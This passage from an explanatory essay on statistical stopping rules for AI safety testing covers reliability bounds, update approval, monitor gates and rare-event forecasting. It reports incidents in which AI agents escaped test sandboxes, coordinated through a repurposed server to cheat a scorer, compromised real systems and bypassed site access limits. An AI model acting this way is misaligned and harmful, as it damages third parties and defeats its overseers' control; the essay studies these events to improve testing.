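Littlewood and Wright instead count the failure and assume the repair changed nothing. One failure raises the required total to 6,635 demands, wherever in the sequence it occurred.

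| First failure at demand | Further clean demands if the count restarts | Further clean demands if the failure stays on the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 |

Restarting is therefore the less cautious policy whenever the failure comes before demand 2,033. A second failure raises the total to 8,402.

The order of the trials matters too. The reactor testers drew their demands at random but ran them in batches, one type of accident at a time. The first failure they saw might not have been the first in the random order, so they had to finish all 4,602 demands before applying the rule. AI testers who run one family of prompts at a time would also have to finish the whole set first.

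The 99% in this rule is a degree of belief, and it doesn't cap the chance of false clearance at 1%. Software that fails its first test gets another chance when testing reaches 6,635 demands, so the two-chance problem recurs. If the failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and repairs don't change it, the software has a 1.0% chance of passing the first test, 1.6% of passing by the second and 2.1% by the third.

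Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a bad repair could also make software arbitrarily less reliable, and that their model leaves this out. This omission matters more for a language model, because retraining it to refuse one kind of request can change how it answers others.

Testers can allow for harmful repairs by restarting the test for each new version with a smaller alpha. In the poison test, they could allow a 2.5% chance of false clearance for the first version and 1.25% for the second, halving it for each later version. The first three versions would then need 368, 437 and 505 clean trials, and each later one about 69 more than the last. The chance of ever clearing an unsafe version stays below 5%, whatever the repairs do, but clean trials of earlier versions no longer count.

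### Predicting future use

Littlewood and Wright prefer a requirement about future use, such as a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. They chose 46 because 4,602 demands without a failure are just enough to support that requirement. The same test record supports only an 82% chance that the next 1,000 demands will all succeed.

Under this requirement, a failure always makes the next test longer. After j failures in N demands, the expected failure rate is (j + 1)/(N + 2), so each failure adds about 4,600 demands to the total required. One failure raises that total to 9,229. Even if the failure came on the last demand of the first test, the second test would need 4,627 demands without a failure.

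Littlewood and Wright consider this a more suitable standard for safety-critical systems. A widely used chat model could hardly meet it, since establishing a 99% chance of a million harmless answers in a row would take about 99 million trials without a harmful answer.

### How much depends on the starting belief

Treating every failure rate as equally likely is a strong assumption, because it gives a 90% probability to rates above 10%, which a few dozen trials without a failure would make implausible. Conservative Bayesian inference assumes less, because the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as the probability that the failure rate is below a given value. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result.

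Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, applied this to Littlewood and Wright's example. To make the comparison fair, they took their statements from the "equally likely" belief. The main one gives a probability of only 1 in 10,000 to a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. For a 99% chance that the next 46 demands succeed, the requirements are:

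| Failures so far | Total demands, all rates equally likely | Total demands, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The "equally likely" belief spreads the remaining 99.99% of the probability over all the higher failure rates. The worst case puts it all on one rate, about 1 in 4,200 for the clean run. Software with that rate gets through 46 demands 98.9% of the time, just short of the requirement. It takes tens of thousands of clean demands to shift belief from this rate to slightly lower ones that started with almost no probability.

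By the same method, a more confident assessor who was already 90% sure that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 would need far fewer clean demands, about 320. Most of the argument is then about what justifies the 90%, and a developer shouldn't be the only judge of that.

After a failure, the assessor must also have given some probability to failure rates that are very low but not zero, because software that has failed can't be perfect and earlier confidence in its perfection no longer helps. Without that belief, the worst case is software that fails on every future demand, and no clean run is long enough to rule it out.

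These calculations assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that this assumption can make reliability claims extremely optimistic. If failures come in clusters, unreliable software can run for long stretches without failing. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), found cases in which a run with no failures gives less confidence than a run with some, because scattered failures are evidence against clustering.

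### What an old model's record says about its replacement

A developer may want to count the previous model's good record in the new one's favour. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much that record is worth. Suppose an assessor knows the old system's failure rate, p, and has confidence c that the new system is no worse. Before any testing, the new system's expected failure rate could then be as high as:

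1 − (1 − p) × c

With an old rate of 1 in 1,000 and 99% confidence that the new system is no worse, this comes to about 1.1%, eleven times the old rate. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, because the assessor's beliefs set no limit on how bad the new system could be if it is worse.

Even if assessors are certain that the new system is better, that doesn't justify starting with the same beliefs they had about the old one. An improvement could turn a system that would certainly fail the test into one that is still unreliable but might pass. Assessors who carried over their old beliefs would then be too optimistic after a test with no failures.

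### Updates that pass one by one and still get worse

Medical software raises the same problem when companies update it often. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated diagnostic programs judged on the share of sick patients they detect and the share of healthy patients they correctly clear. An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and at most 5 percentage points worse on the other.

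In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between updates. The simulation used a simple policy of comparing each update with the last approved version, using a 5% test. About nine updates were approved over 200 rounds, and both measures fell from 79% to 72%. Each approved update was acceptable by itself, but together they made the program clearly worse. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

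Comparing every update with the original version has a different weakness. In another simulation, the original was poor and the proposed updates alternately got better and worse. Nearly any update could beat the original, so this policy approved about 42 of them, and the program's accuracy rose and fell with the proposals.

Feng, Emerson and Simon designed two policies to prevent both problems. Each combines three methods:

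- **Gate-keeping.** The policy compares an update with previously approved versions in order, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first comparison it fails. Since the update must pass them all, each comparison can use the update's full error allowance.
- **Group sequential testing.** Each comparison can have several interim looks as patient data accumulate, with a spending function dividing its allowance among them.
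- **Alpha-investing.** The policy treats permitted error as a budget. Each new update spends part of the budget, and later events pay some back.

The first policy limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds to 0.2. The error allowance used by a test becomes available again once the test leaves the window. The second policy also restores allowance whenever an update proves better than the previous benchmark on both measures. It limits bad approvals in proportion to these proven improvements, so a company that has made more of them can get further updates approved more easily.

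In the simulation of gradual decline, both new policies approved about one update on average, and accuracy ended near 78%. But they were slower than the simple policy to approve good updates. When every proposed update improved both measures by 4 points, accuracy over the period averaged about 75% under the new policies and 77% under the simple one, although all ended at about 80%.

Neither policy protects a product indefinitely. An allowance of 0.2 bad approvals per 15 rounds adds up to more than two over 200 rounds. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest having human experts review the product thoroughly every couple of years and using an automatic policy for the updates in between.

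The guarantees also assume fairly stable conditions. When the ranking of old and new versions kept changing over time, the first policy ended with 63% accuracy, while keeping the original version gave 77%. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, replaced the fixed policy with one that learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates. The new policy can also have the program decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. The average loss stays below that fixed loss plus a chosen margin, provided conditions change gradually. An AI developer can't rely on gradual change, since a newly published attack can suddenly raise a model's harm rate. A limit on average loss also offers little protection if a single failure could be catastrophic.

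A developer that releases each model because it is "not much worse than the last one" is following the simple policy that led to the decline. A fixed limit on the unsafe rate prevents models from drifting past it unnoticed, though they can still get steadily worse until they reach it.

### Choosing among checkpoints and reusing test items

Developers often have many checkpoints to choose from. Testing ten and releasing whichever one passes gives little protection, for the same reason that letting one model take the test ten times does. With the Bonferroni correction, each checkpoint would need 528 clean trials. It usually takes fewer trials to choose one checkpoint on any basis and then run 299 new trials on that one alone. Testing a second candidate if the first fails would give the developer another chance to pass, so the developer has to reserve some alpha for it in advance.

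A model trained on the failures that testers found may refuse the prompts that exposed them without being any safer on others. Those prompts are still worth rerunning to check that the repair worked, but clearing the model for deployment requires new ones.

Developers can also fit a model to test items without seeing them. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tried 50 changes to a medical prediction model and learned only whether each one passed. The test reused the same 100 cases, with a permitted error of 10%. The original model was already the best possible, so no change should have passed. By repeating whatever had passed, the developer got at least one inferior change approved 75% of the time. On the test cases, accuracy appeared to improve when it had actually fallen.

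They propose reporting only pass or fail and dividing the permitted error among all the tests that could follow. Since each result can influence the next proposal, 15 rounds have 32,767 possible tests, and dividing the error equally among that many makes approval very hard. Feng, Pennello and colleagues make approval easier by passing the error allowance from each approved change on to later tests and accounting for how similar successive versions are. In a simulation with 15 rounds of mostly good updates, equal division approved two updates on average, while their best method approved 5.5.

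Release testing can be simpler because it can end at the first pass. If testers keep the prompts secret and report only pass or fail, the developer hears only "fail" before clearance. Its next version can't depend on any details of the test, so 15 rounds allow only 15 possible tests. Testers could then use one secret set of 568 randomly drawn poison prompts for up to 15 versions, clear the first version that answers all of them harmlessly, and keep the chance of false clearance below 5%. The developer wouldn't learn what to repair, so it would need a separate set of prompts whose failures it may study.

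### Which changes can testers judge from old logs?

For AI agents, the change is often to the controls around the model, which makes old records more useful. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose every action first goes to a monitor, a second model that scores the action's risk. A gate then lets the action through, stops the task, or refuses the action and lets the agent try something else. The paper examines how far logs of past tasks can predict harm after the gate or the model changes. Its method replays each logged task up to the point where the new system would first act differently.

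| Change | What existing logs can show | What else testers need |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter gate that stops the task | The harm that remains, if the log records when each harm occurred | A decision on how to count stopped tasks |
| A gate that refuses an action and allows a retry | Results for tasks in which it would never refuse | Similar logged cases, new runs, or a range of possible results |
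| A new model | Results for tasks in which it acts exactly as the old one did | The same, with new runs usually starting from the beginning |

The replay assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't know about the new gate. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the gate in its instructions, it abandoned tasks more often than predicted from the logs.

The main experiment used 7,200 logged tasks on a simulated computer. The researchers considered two gates that allow retries and decided in advance to approve a gate only if the evidence put its harm rate at 25% or less and its task success at 37% or more. The logs contained no refusals, so the possible harm rates ranged widely, from 24% to 35% for the first gate and from 10% to 45% for the second. Both ranges cross the 25% limit, so neither settled whether to approve the gate.

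Zhao and colleagues then restored saved copies of the computer's state and reran only the tasks that each gate would have interrupted, starting from the first refusal. This gave harm rates of 27.9% for the first gate and 15.8% for the second, compared with 28.8% and 16.5% in live tests. They rejected the first gate and approved the second, and the live results would have led them to the same decisions. The reruns used half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach those decisions, not counting the calls that produced the original logs. If they had treated every refusal as the end of the task, they would have put the first gate's harm rate at 24.5% and wrongly approved it.

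Incomplete logs weaken the evidence even for gates that only stop the task. Zhao and colleagues could show that one gate's harm rate was at most 6.4% when they had a record of when harm occurred, but only that it was at most 15.9% without that record, because some of the harm might have happened before the gate intervened. Running more tasks with the same incomplete logging would not have solved this problem.

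Replacing the model made the old logs useless for replay. The new model reproduced none of 99 logged tasks, while the old model reproduced all of them under the same conditions.

If a stricter output filter in the poison test ends the task when it blocks an answer, testers can run it on the recorded answers. Clean runs stay clean because the filter only blocks answers. If users can reword a blocked request and try again, testers need new trials. They also need new trials whenever the model is retrained.

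Reruns from saved states may also be too imprecise for low harm rates. In Zhao and colleagues' four comparisons, the live harm rate was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than the rate predicted from the reruns. An error of 0.8 points hardly matters when the limit is 25%, but it could make a model at the unsafe rate of 1% look almost as safe as one at 0.1%.

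## When does further testing cost more than it is worth?

Testers can use optimal stopping, a branch of decision theory, to decide whether another round of testing is worth its cost. They estimate how much harm the round would prevent on average, run it if that exceeds the cost, and otherwise stop. A limit on false clearance, by contrast, determines how much evidence testers need without accounting for whether that evidence is worth the cost of gathering it.

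### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is unsafe. It tests the model in rounds, each perhaps a day's work by a red team. Each round has a 20% chance of exposing an unsafe model and never flags a safe one. The developer holds the model back if a round exposes it and otherwise releases it when testing ends. Releasing an unsafe model would cost as much as 1,000 rounds of testing.

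The first round has a 2% chance of preventing that loss (10% × 20%), so its expected benefit is 20 times its cost. Each clean round makes it less likely that the model is unsafe, which makes the next round less valuable. After n clean rounds, the odds that the model is unsafe are (1/9) × 0.8^n.

| Clean rounds so far | Chance that the model is unsafe | Value of the next round, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
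| 0 | 10% | 20 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 7.0 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| 13 | 0.61% | 1.2 |
| 14 | 0.49% | 0.97 |

After 14 clean rounds, the expected benefit of another is slightly less than the resources it would use, so the developer stops. It doesn't have to look further ahead, because later rounds would bring even less benefit. Releasing the model untested would cause an average loss equivalent to 100 rounds of testing. Under this rule the average loss is equivalent to about 17.5 rounds, made up of 13 rounds of testing and remaining risk equivalent to about 4.5.

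Testing stops after 25 clean rounds if the loss is ten times as large, and after 35 if it is a hundred times as large. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the loss, because about ten more clean rounds cut the odds tenfold.

### When the rounds can't find the failure

If a weaker test exposes an unsafe model in only 5% of rounds, the developer stops after 34 rounds, with a 1.9% chance remaining that the model is unsafe. At a 1% detection rate, the first round is worth exactly what it costs. Below that rate, no testing is worth its cost, so the developer runs none and the chance that the model is unsafe stays at 10%.

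That result means only that this kind of testing isn't worth doing. It doesn't justify releasing the model, because the expected loss from release is still equivalent to 100 rounds of testing. The developer needs a better test or stronger safeguards, or it has to hold the model back.

A developer that overrates its test is worse off. If it believes each round has a 20% chance of detecting the failure, but the test can't detect it at all, the developer will stop after 14 clean rounds and estimate the risk at 0.5% when it is still 10%.

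Even some doubt about what the test can detect changes the answer. Suppose there is a one in five chance that an unsafe model's failure is of a kind the rounds can't reveal. Testing then stops after 13 clean rounds, when the chance that the model is unsafe is 2.6%, and no number of further rounds can bring that chance below 2.2%.

The 20% therefore needs its own evidence. Kaur recommends a positive control: running the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability and counting how often it succeeds. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

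Testers also need to know how often the procedure breaks acceptable models. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time, so one failed campaign favours safety by 9 to 1. If ordinary prompts draw harmful answers from an unsafe model 0.1% of the time and from an acceptable one half as often, it would take about 4,400 harmless answers to provide equally strong evidence. But if the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure favours safety by only 1.5 to 1, and at 90% it provides no evidence either way. Developers therefore can't judge whether an expensive campaign is worthwhile from its success rate against unsafe models alone.

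### From losses to a sample size

Kaur uses the same kind of reasoning to work out how much evidence a release needs. Let the loss ratio, L, be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release has the lower expected cost if:

P(unsafe) × L ≤ P(acceptable)

The odds that the model is unsafe must therefore be at most 1/L after testing. The results divide the odds from before testing, O, by the likelihood ratio in favour of the safe rate, so that ratio must be at least L × O.

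Take a regulator that considers an unsafe release a hundred times as costly as a delay and starts from even odds. It needs a ratio of 100 to 1. With Kaur's usual safe rate of half the unsafe rate, that takes these clean runs:

| Unsafe rate | Harmless answers needed in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |

Kaur considers the first comfortably within reach of current practice and the last beyond it.

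These are the shortest runs that could satisfy the regulator, and most acceptable models would fail at least once during them. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% has a 1% chance of completing 915 trials without a failure. The regulator can let testers continue after a failure, because each failure halves the ratio and about 138 more harmless answers restore it. A model at the safe rate then takes about 3,000 trials on average to reach a ratio of 100 to 1.

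This threshold doesn't depend on the price of a trial, so the regulator needs the same 92,097 harmless answers whether each costs a cent or $10. At $10 each, the run costs about $920,000. If the release isn't worth that much to the developer, the developer should abandon it, because an untested model is no safer when testing is expensive.

### Whose probabilities, and whose losses?

Nobody knows the chance that a new frontier model is unsafe. The worked example's answer depends on that starting belief about as much as on the size of the loss:

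| Starting chance that the model is unsafe | Loss of 1,000 rounds | Loss of 10,000 rounds | Loss of 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 clean rounds | 14 | 24 |
| 10% | 14 | 25 | 35 |
| 50% | 24 | 35 | 45 |

A confident developer and a sceptical regulator who agree on the loss could thus differ by 20 rounds on how much testing is enough. Kaur's formula multiplies its two inputs, so a developer can justify weaker evidence by lowering either one. Kaur wants developers to publish both inputs and the likelihood ratio they achieved. A reader who disagrees about the starting odds can then redo the calculation.

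If a loss is infinite, any chance of preventing it justifies another round, so testing never ends. If the loss is finite, even one as large as a billion rounds of testing calls for only 76 clean rounds, provided every round has the same independent 20% chance of exposing an unsafe model. But if we include the earlier one in five chance that the tests can't find the failure at all, the risk never falls below 2.2%, which leaves an expected loss of 22 million rounds. For catastrophic failures, then, the most important question is whether the tests could find the failure, and repeating them doesn't answer it.

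Developers also bear the whole cost of testing and delay but not all of the harm. If the developer in the example would bear a tenth of the loss, it stops after 4 clean rounds instead of 14, with a 4.4% chance that the model is unsafe. If it would bear a hundredth, it doesn't test at all. Even a careful and honest developer would make these choices if it counted only its own losses.

One remedy is to let the developer decide when to stop testing, but not how much evidence approval requires. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models drug approval this way. At each step, a company chooses the size of its next trial or gives up. The regulator approves the drug only if an e-process reaches 1/alpha, so the company's choices can't raise the chance of approving an ineffective drug above alpha.

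The company has to look more than one trial ahead. The next trial may be too small to win approval by itself but still worth running because two more trials could win it. Artola Velasco and colleagues find the company's best strategy by dynamic programming, which starts from the last possible trial, works out in which situations it would be worth running, and then moves back one trial at a time.

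One proposal has the regulator refund part of a drug's trial costs if it approves the drug, so that companies don't give up too soon on drugs that would benefit the public. In simulations based on antibiotic development, the best refund raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard trials that have no interim decisions. The main model limits alpha, the false-positive rate, but otherwise includes no harm from approving a bad drug, so an AI regulator couldn't simply copy the refund. The division of roles between company and regulator looks more useful, because a developer that stopped testing early would have no clearance to launch, whereas today it could launch anyway.

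### When the test itself does damage

Further testing takes money and time. Tests of hacking ability can also cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent, because testers give a capable model a target and usually turn off its safeguards.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated test machines during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they turned a software server into a message board and pooled their discoveries there, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About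 1,200 agents used the board, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary in that report. The agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

The scorer the models were trying to fool didn't work the way they expected, and the attack didn't raise their scores. OpenAI afterwards quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused some training of new models. It reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

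Most of the trouble came from tasks where further trials were least likely to be informative. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. A developer that had stopped testing on these tasks would have lost little information and might have avoided much of the incident.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one run, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*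 reports that a later review raised the number of incidents from three to four, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a campaign of 92,097 hacking trials would include about four break-ins. This is only a rough guide, since four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise and the rate depends heavily on how well the testers contain the model. (A chat model answering poison questions in a closed test poses no comparable risk.)

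Testers can count such accidents in the cost of a round. If each round in the worked example had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that cost as much as 1,000 rounds, the cost of a round would double, and testing would stop after 11 clean rounds instead of 14. That cost is hard to estimate, partly because developers revise their view of what happened. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it was calling Claude's actions misaligned. When its researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked.

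Containment reduces the risk of a test, but it can also make the test less informative. Anthropic asked in its July report how to weigh the realism of internet access against the risk. It had not intended its own tests to have internet access, but the British AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 a connection, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet there too. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Testing under those conditions would be safer, but it would measure the product instead of what the model can do without the product's safeguards.

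Some precautions barely reduce a test's realism. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution, state which systems are off limits, and monitor runs as they happen. OpenAI has adopted a stopping rule for the tests themselves. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of its most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

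Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes further incidents in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around access restrictions on others. Some of the sites in the report belonged to American government agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

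### Stopping when the score is precise enough

In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a tool for reducing the computing costs of evaluations, some of which now use hundreds of millions of tokens, the units of text a model processes. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that evaluators often run every task the same number of times, even when some scores are already clear and others are not. AISI had also found that tight budgets make agents look less capable than they are, so evaluators could use the compute they save for better elicitation.

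The optstop tool tracks a 97% credible interval, a range that contains the true score with 97% probability if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right. It stops testing on a group of tasks once this interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. It also stops if the interval is wider but has almost stopped shrinking, which it checks by fitting a line to the recent widths and seeing whether the slope is close to zero. It can use the same two rules to decide when to stop repeating a single task.

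A run of failures quickly produces a narrow interval, although the model may succeed rarely and not have done so yet. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, so the interval has to be narrower than 1 percentage point. In a simplified version with independent trials and all success rates equally likely at the start, this raises the number of consecutive failures needed to stop from 68 to 348.

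*Knowing When to Stop*, the accompanying paper, tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score (pass or fail, ratings from 0 to 10, and continuous scores) with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials. The researcher ran all of them, noted where optstop would have stopped, and compared the shortened and full results from the same run. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the score by at most 2.2 percentage points.

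The results are less reassuring for rare harms. The lowest pass-or-fail score was about 5%, so the extra caution for scores below 1% was never used. In that setting, the paired comparison couldn't rule out a difference of 2.5 points between the shortened and full runs, which is half the score. The comparison was also inconclusive in two other settings. Pooling all nine settings clearly indicated that stopping early made no practical difference, but the pooled analysis assumes that the settings are similar, so its conclusion about the unclear settings relies partly on data from the clear ones.

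A separate test examined the extra caution on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the caution, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. With it, optstop stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But this test applied the caution to any estimate below 10%, whereas the released tool's default threshold is 1%. If the tool had gone by the 2.7% estimate, that default wouldn't have triggered the caution.

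Optstop has other limitations when used to clear an AI system for deployment. Its statistical model keeps each task's success rate at or above 0.25% for numerical stability, so it can't support a claim that harm is rarer than about 1 in 400. In simulations with tasks of varying difficulty, its 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time.

Optstop has no term for the loss from releasing an unsafe model. It treats a trivia quiz and a weapons test alike if their intervals are equally wide. An interval from 0.5% to 1.4% is narrow enough for it to stop testing, even though the developer still doesn't know whether the harm rate is above a safety threshold of 1%. The paper explains that optstop stops when an estimate is precise, rather than when the evidence favours one hypothesis, because evaluators often want to describe a model's performance.

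What happened at OpenAI also suggests a problem with the extra caution, which assigns more trials to tasks the model almost never solves. In a hacking test, those may be the tasks on which agents start looking for other ways out. An evaluator who uses it in such a test should first check that the tasks can be solved.

### Does it matter why the testers stopped?

*Knowing When to Stop* defends its method with the Stopping Rule Principle, which it traces to a 1947 review by the statistician George Barnard and a 1988 book by James Berger and Robert Wolpert. A Bayesian conclusion depends only on the starting belief and on how probable the results are under each hypothesis, so the testers' reason for stopping doesn't affect it.

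Suppose two teams run the poison test and each gets one harmful answer in 473 trials. The first team had planned 473 trials. The second had planned to stop at 299, but saw a failure and carried on. A Bayesian would draw the same conclusion in both cases, because the model did the same thing and the testers' plans don't change the evidence about it. Starting from even odds between harm rates of 0.1% and 1%, both teams should now favour the lower rate by about 7 to 1.

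A frequentist judges a method by how often it goes wrong, and replies that the second team gave the model two chances to pass. The team's method clears a model with a 1% unsafe rate 7.6% of the time, and a regulator that approves methods for use on many models has to consider how often that happens.

Bayesian testers can run into the same problem. Suppose they treat all harm rates as equally likely at the start, check after every trial, and clear the model once they are 95% sure that its rate is below 1%. They will clear it after 298 trials with no failures, 472 with one, or 627 with two. Each total is one trial fewer than in the matching fixed plan from earlier. Because the model can pass at any of these points, one with a harm rate of exactly 1% again has well over a 5% chance of being cleared.

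Bayesians would answer that few models have a harm rate of exactly 1%. If harm rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, at most 5% of the models these testers cleared would be unsafe, however often they checked the results. But real harm rates aren't spread evenly, and a developer that tunes each model until it barely passes will produce many close to the limit. The guarantee is an average over the models the testers expected to see, so anyone who doubts that expectation has a reason to ask how they decided to stop.

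The principle also requires that the starting belief not depend on the results. Optstop doesn't fully meet this condition, because for individual tasks it adjusts the starting belief to the scores so far. The paper acknowledges this but argues that the adjustment fades as trials accumulate, and that the belief used for whole groups of tasks is fixed.

Both sides can accept some stopping rules. If testers compare only the two stated rates, start from even odds and clear the model when the evidence reaches 20 to 1 in favor of the safe rate, a Bayesian puts the chance that a cleared model is unsafe at just under 5%. By Ville's inequality, a model at the unsafe rate also has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that threshold. A developer can use any starting belief to decide whether to pay for another round, as long as that belief can't lower the 20-to-1 threshold for clearance.

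## How can testing end when the failure is too rare to appear in it?

By the rule of three, three million harmless answers in a row support a harm rate below one in a million. At one in a million, a billion uses would still produce a thousand harmful answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. Testers who care about rarer failures can try to learn more from each trial or continue testing after release, but both approaches require an assumption that they don't have enough trials to check.

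### What a long clean run predicts

Suppose testers have seen n harmless answers and want the chance that the next m will be harmless too. If they start by treating every harm rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance of N harmless answers in a row, averaged over all those rates, is:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

Dividing the chance of n + m harmless answers by the chance of the first n gives:

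P(next m harmless, given n harmless) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. After three million clean trials, the odds are about even that the next three million uses will all be harmless, and the chance that the next billion will all be harmless is 0.3%.

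A different starting belief changes these figures, but usually not enough. The Jeffreys prior, another common way to represent "no prior knowledge", puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. It raises the 50% figure to 71% and the 0.3% figure to 5.5%.

Only a belief that the model might never fail makes a large difference. Salako and Muhammad consider software that may be fault-free. Fault-free software will survive any number of future demands, so an assessor's confidence that the software will do so is at least the probability that it is fault-free. But testing can hardly distinguish fault-free software from software that fails very rarely. If a model either never fails or fails on average once in 100 million trials, and both seem equally likely, three million trials without a failure raise the probability that it never fails from 50% to only 50.7%.

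It is hard to believe that a language model could be perfect, because it chooses its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27%. An automated judge scored the answers, and its mistakes may account for some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless.

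### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, about systems such as flight controls, for which a common target is one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of combining several programs and multiplying their failure rates. This is valid only if the programs fail independently, and confirming that would take just as much testing.

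Trials are easier to run on chat models, since each may take seconds and a developer can run thousands at once. A large company might be able to collect three billion answers. Scoring them is harder, because a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would leave people with 300,000 answers to read. The requests would also still have to be independent and resemble real use.

Salako and Muhammad accept that showing ultra-high reliability is often infeasible. A Bayesian assessor can start from more confident beliefs, but has to justify them with something other than the test.

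### Forecasting from near misses

A test usually records one answer per request and marks it harmful or harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. This might be 1 in 10,000 for one request and 1 in a billion for another. An ordinary test would probably mark both harmless, although the first is 100,000 times as likely to produce the harmful behaviour each time an answer is sampled.

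A larger set of requests will usually include some with higher elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases, which lets them forecast these probabilities for far more requests than they tested. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line relating each of these scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and extend the line to make the forecast. The method comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape.

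If we write the probability as 10^−k, the straight line means that k shrinks by the same factor every time the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example, k falls from 6 to 4 within the test, so the forecast keeps multiplying it by two-thirds:

| Most dangerous requests | Elicitation probability at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
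| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 15 | forecast |

No request in the test came close to producing harm reliably, but among a million users, someone would probably send a request that produces harm about one time in 15.

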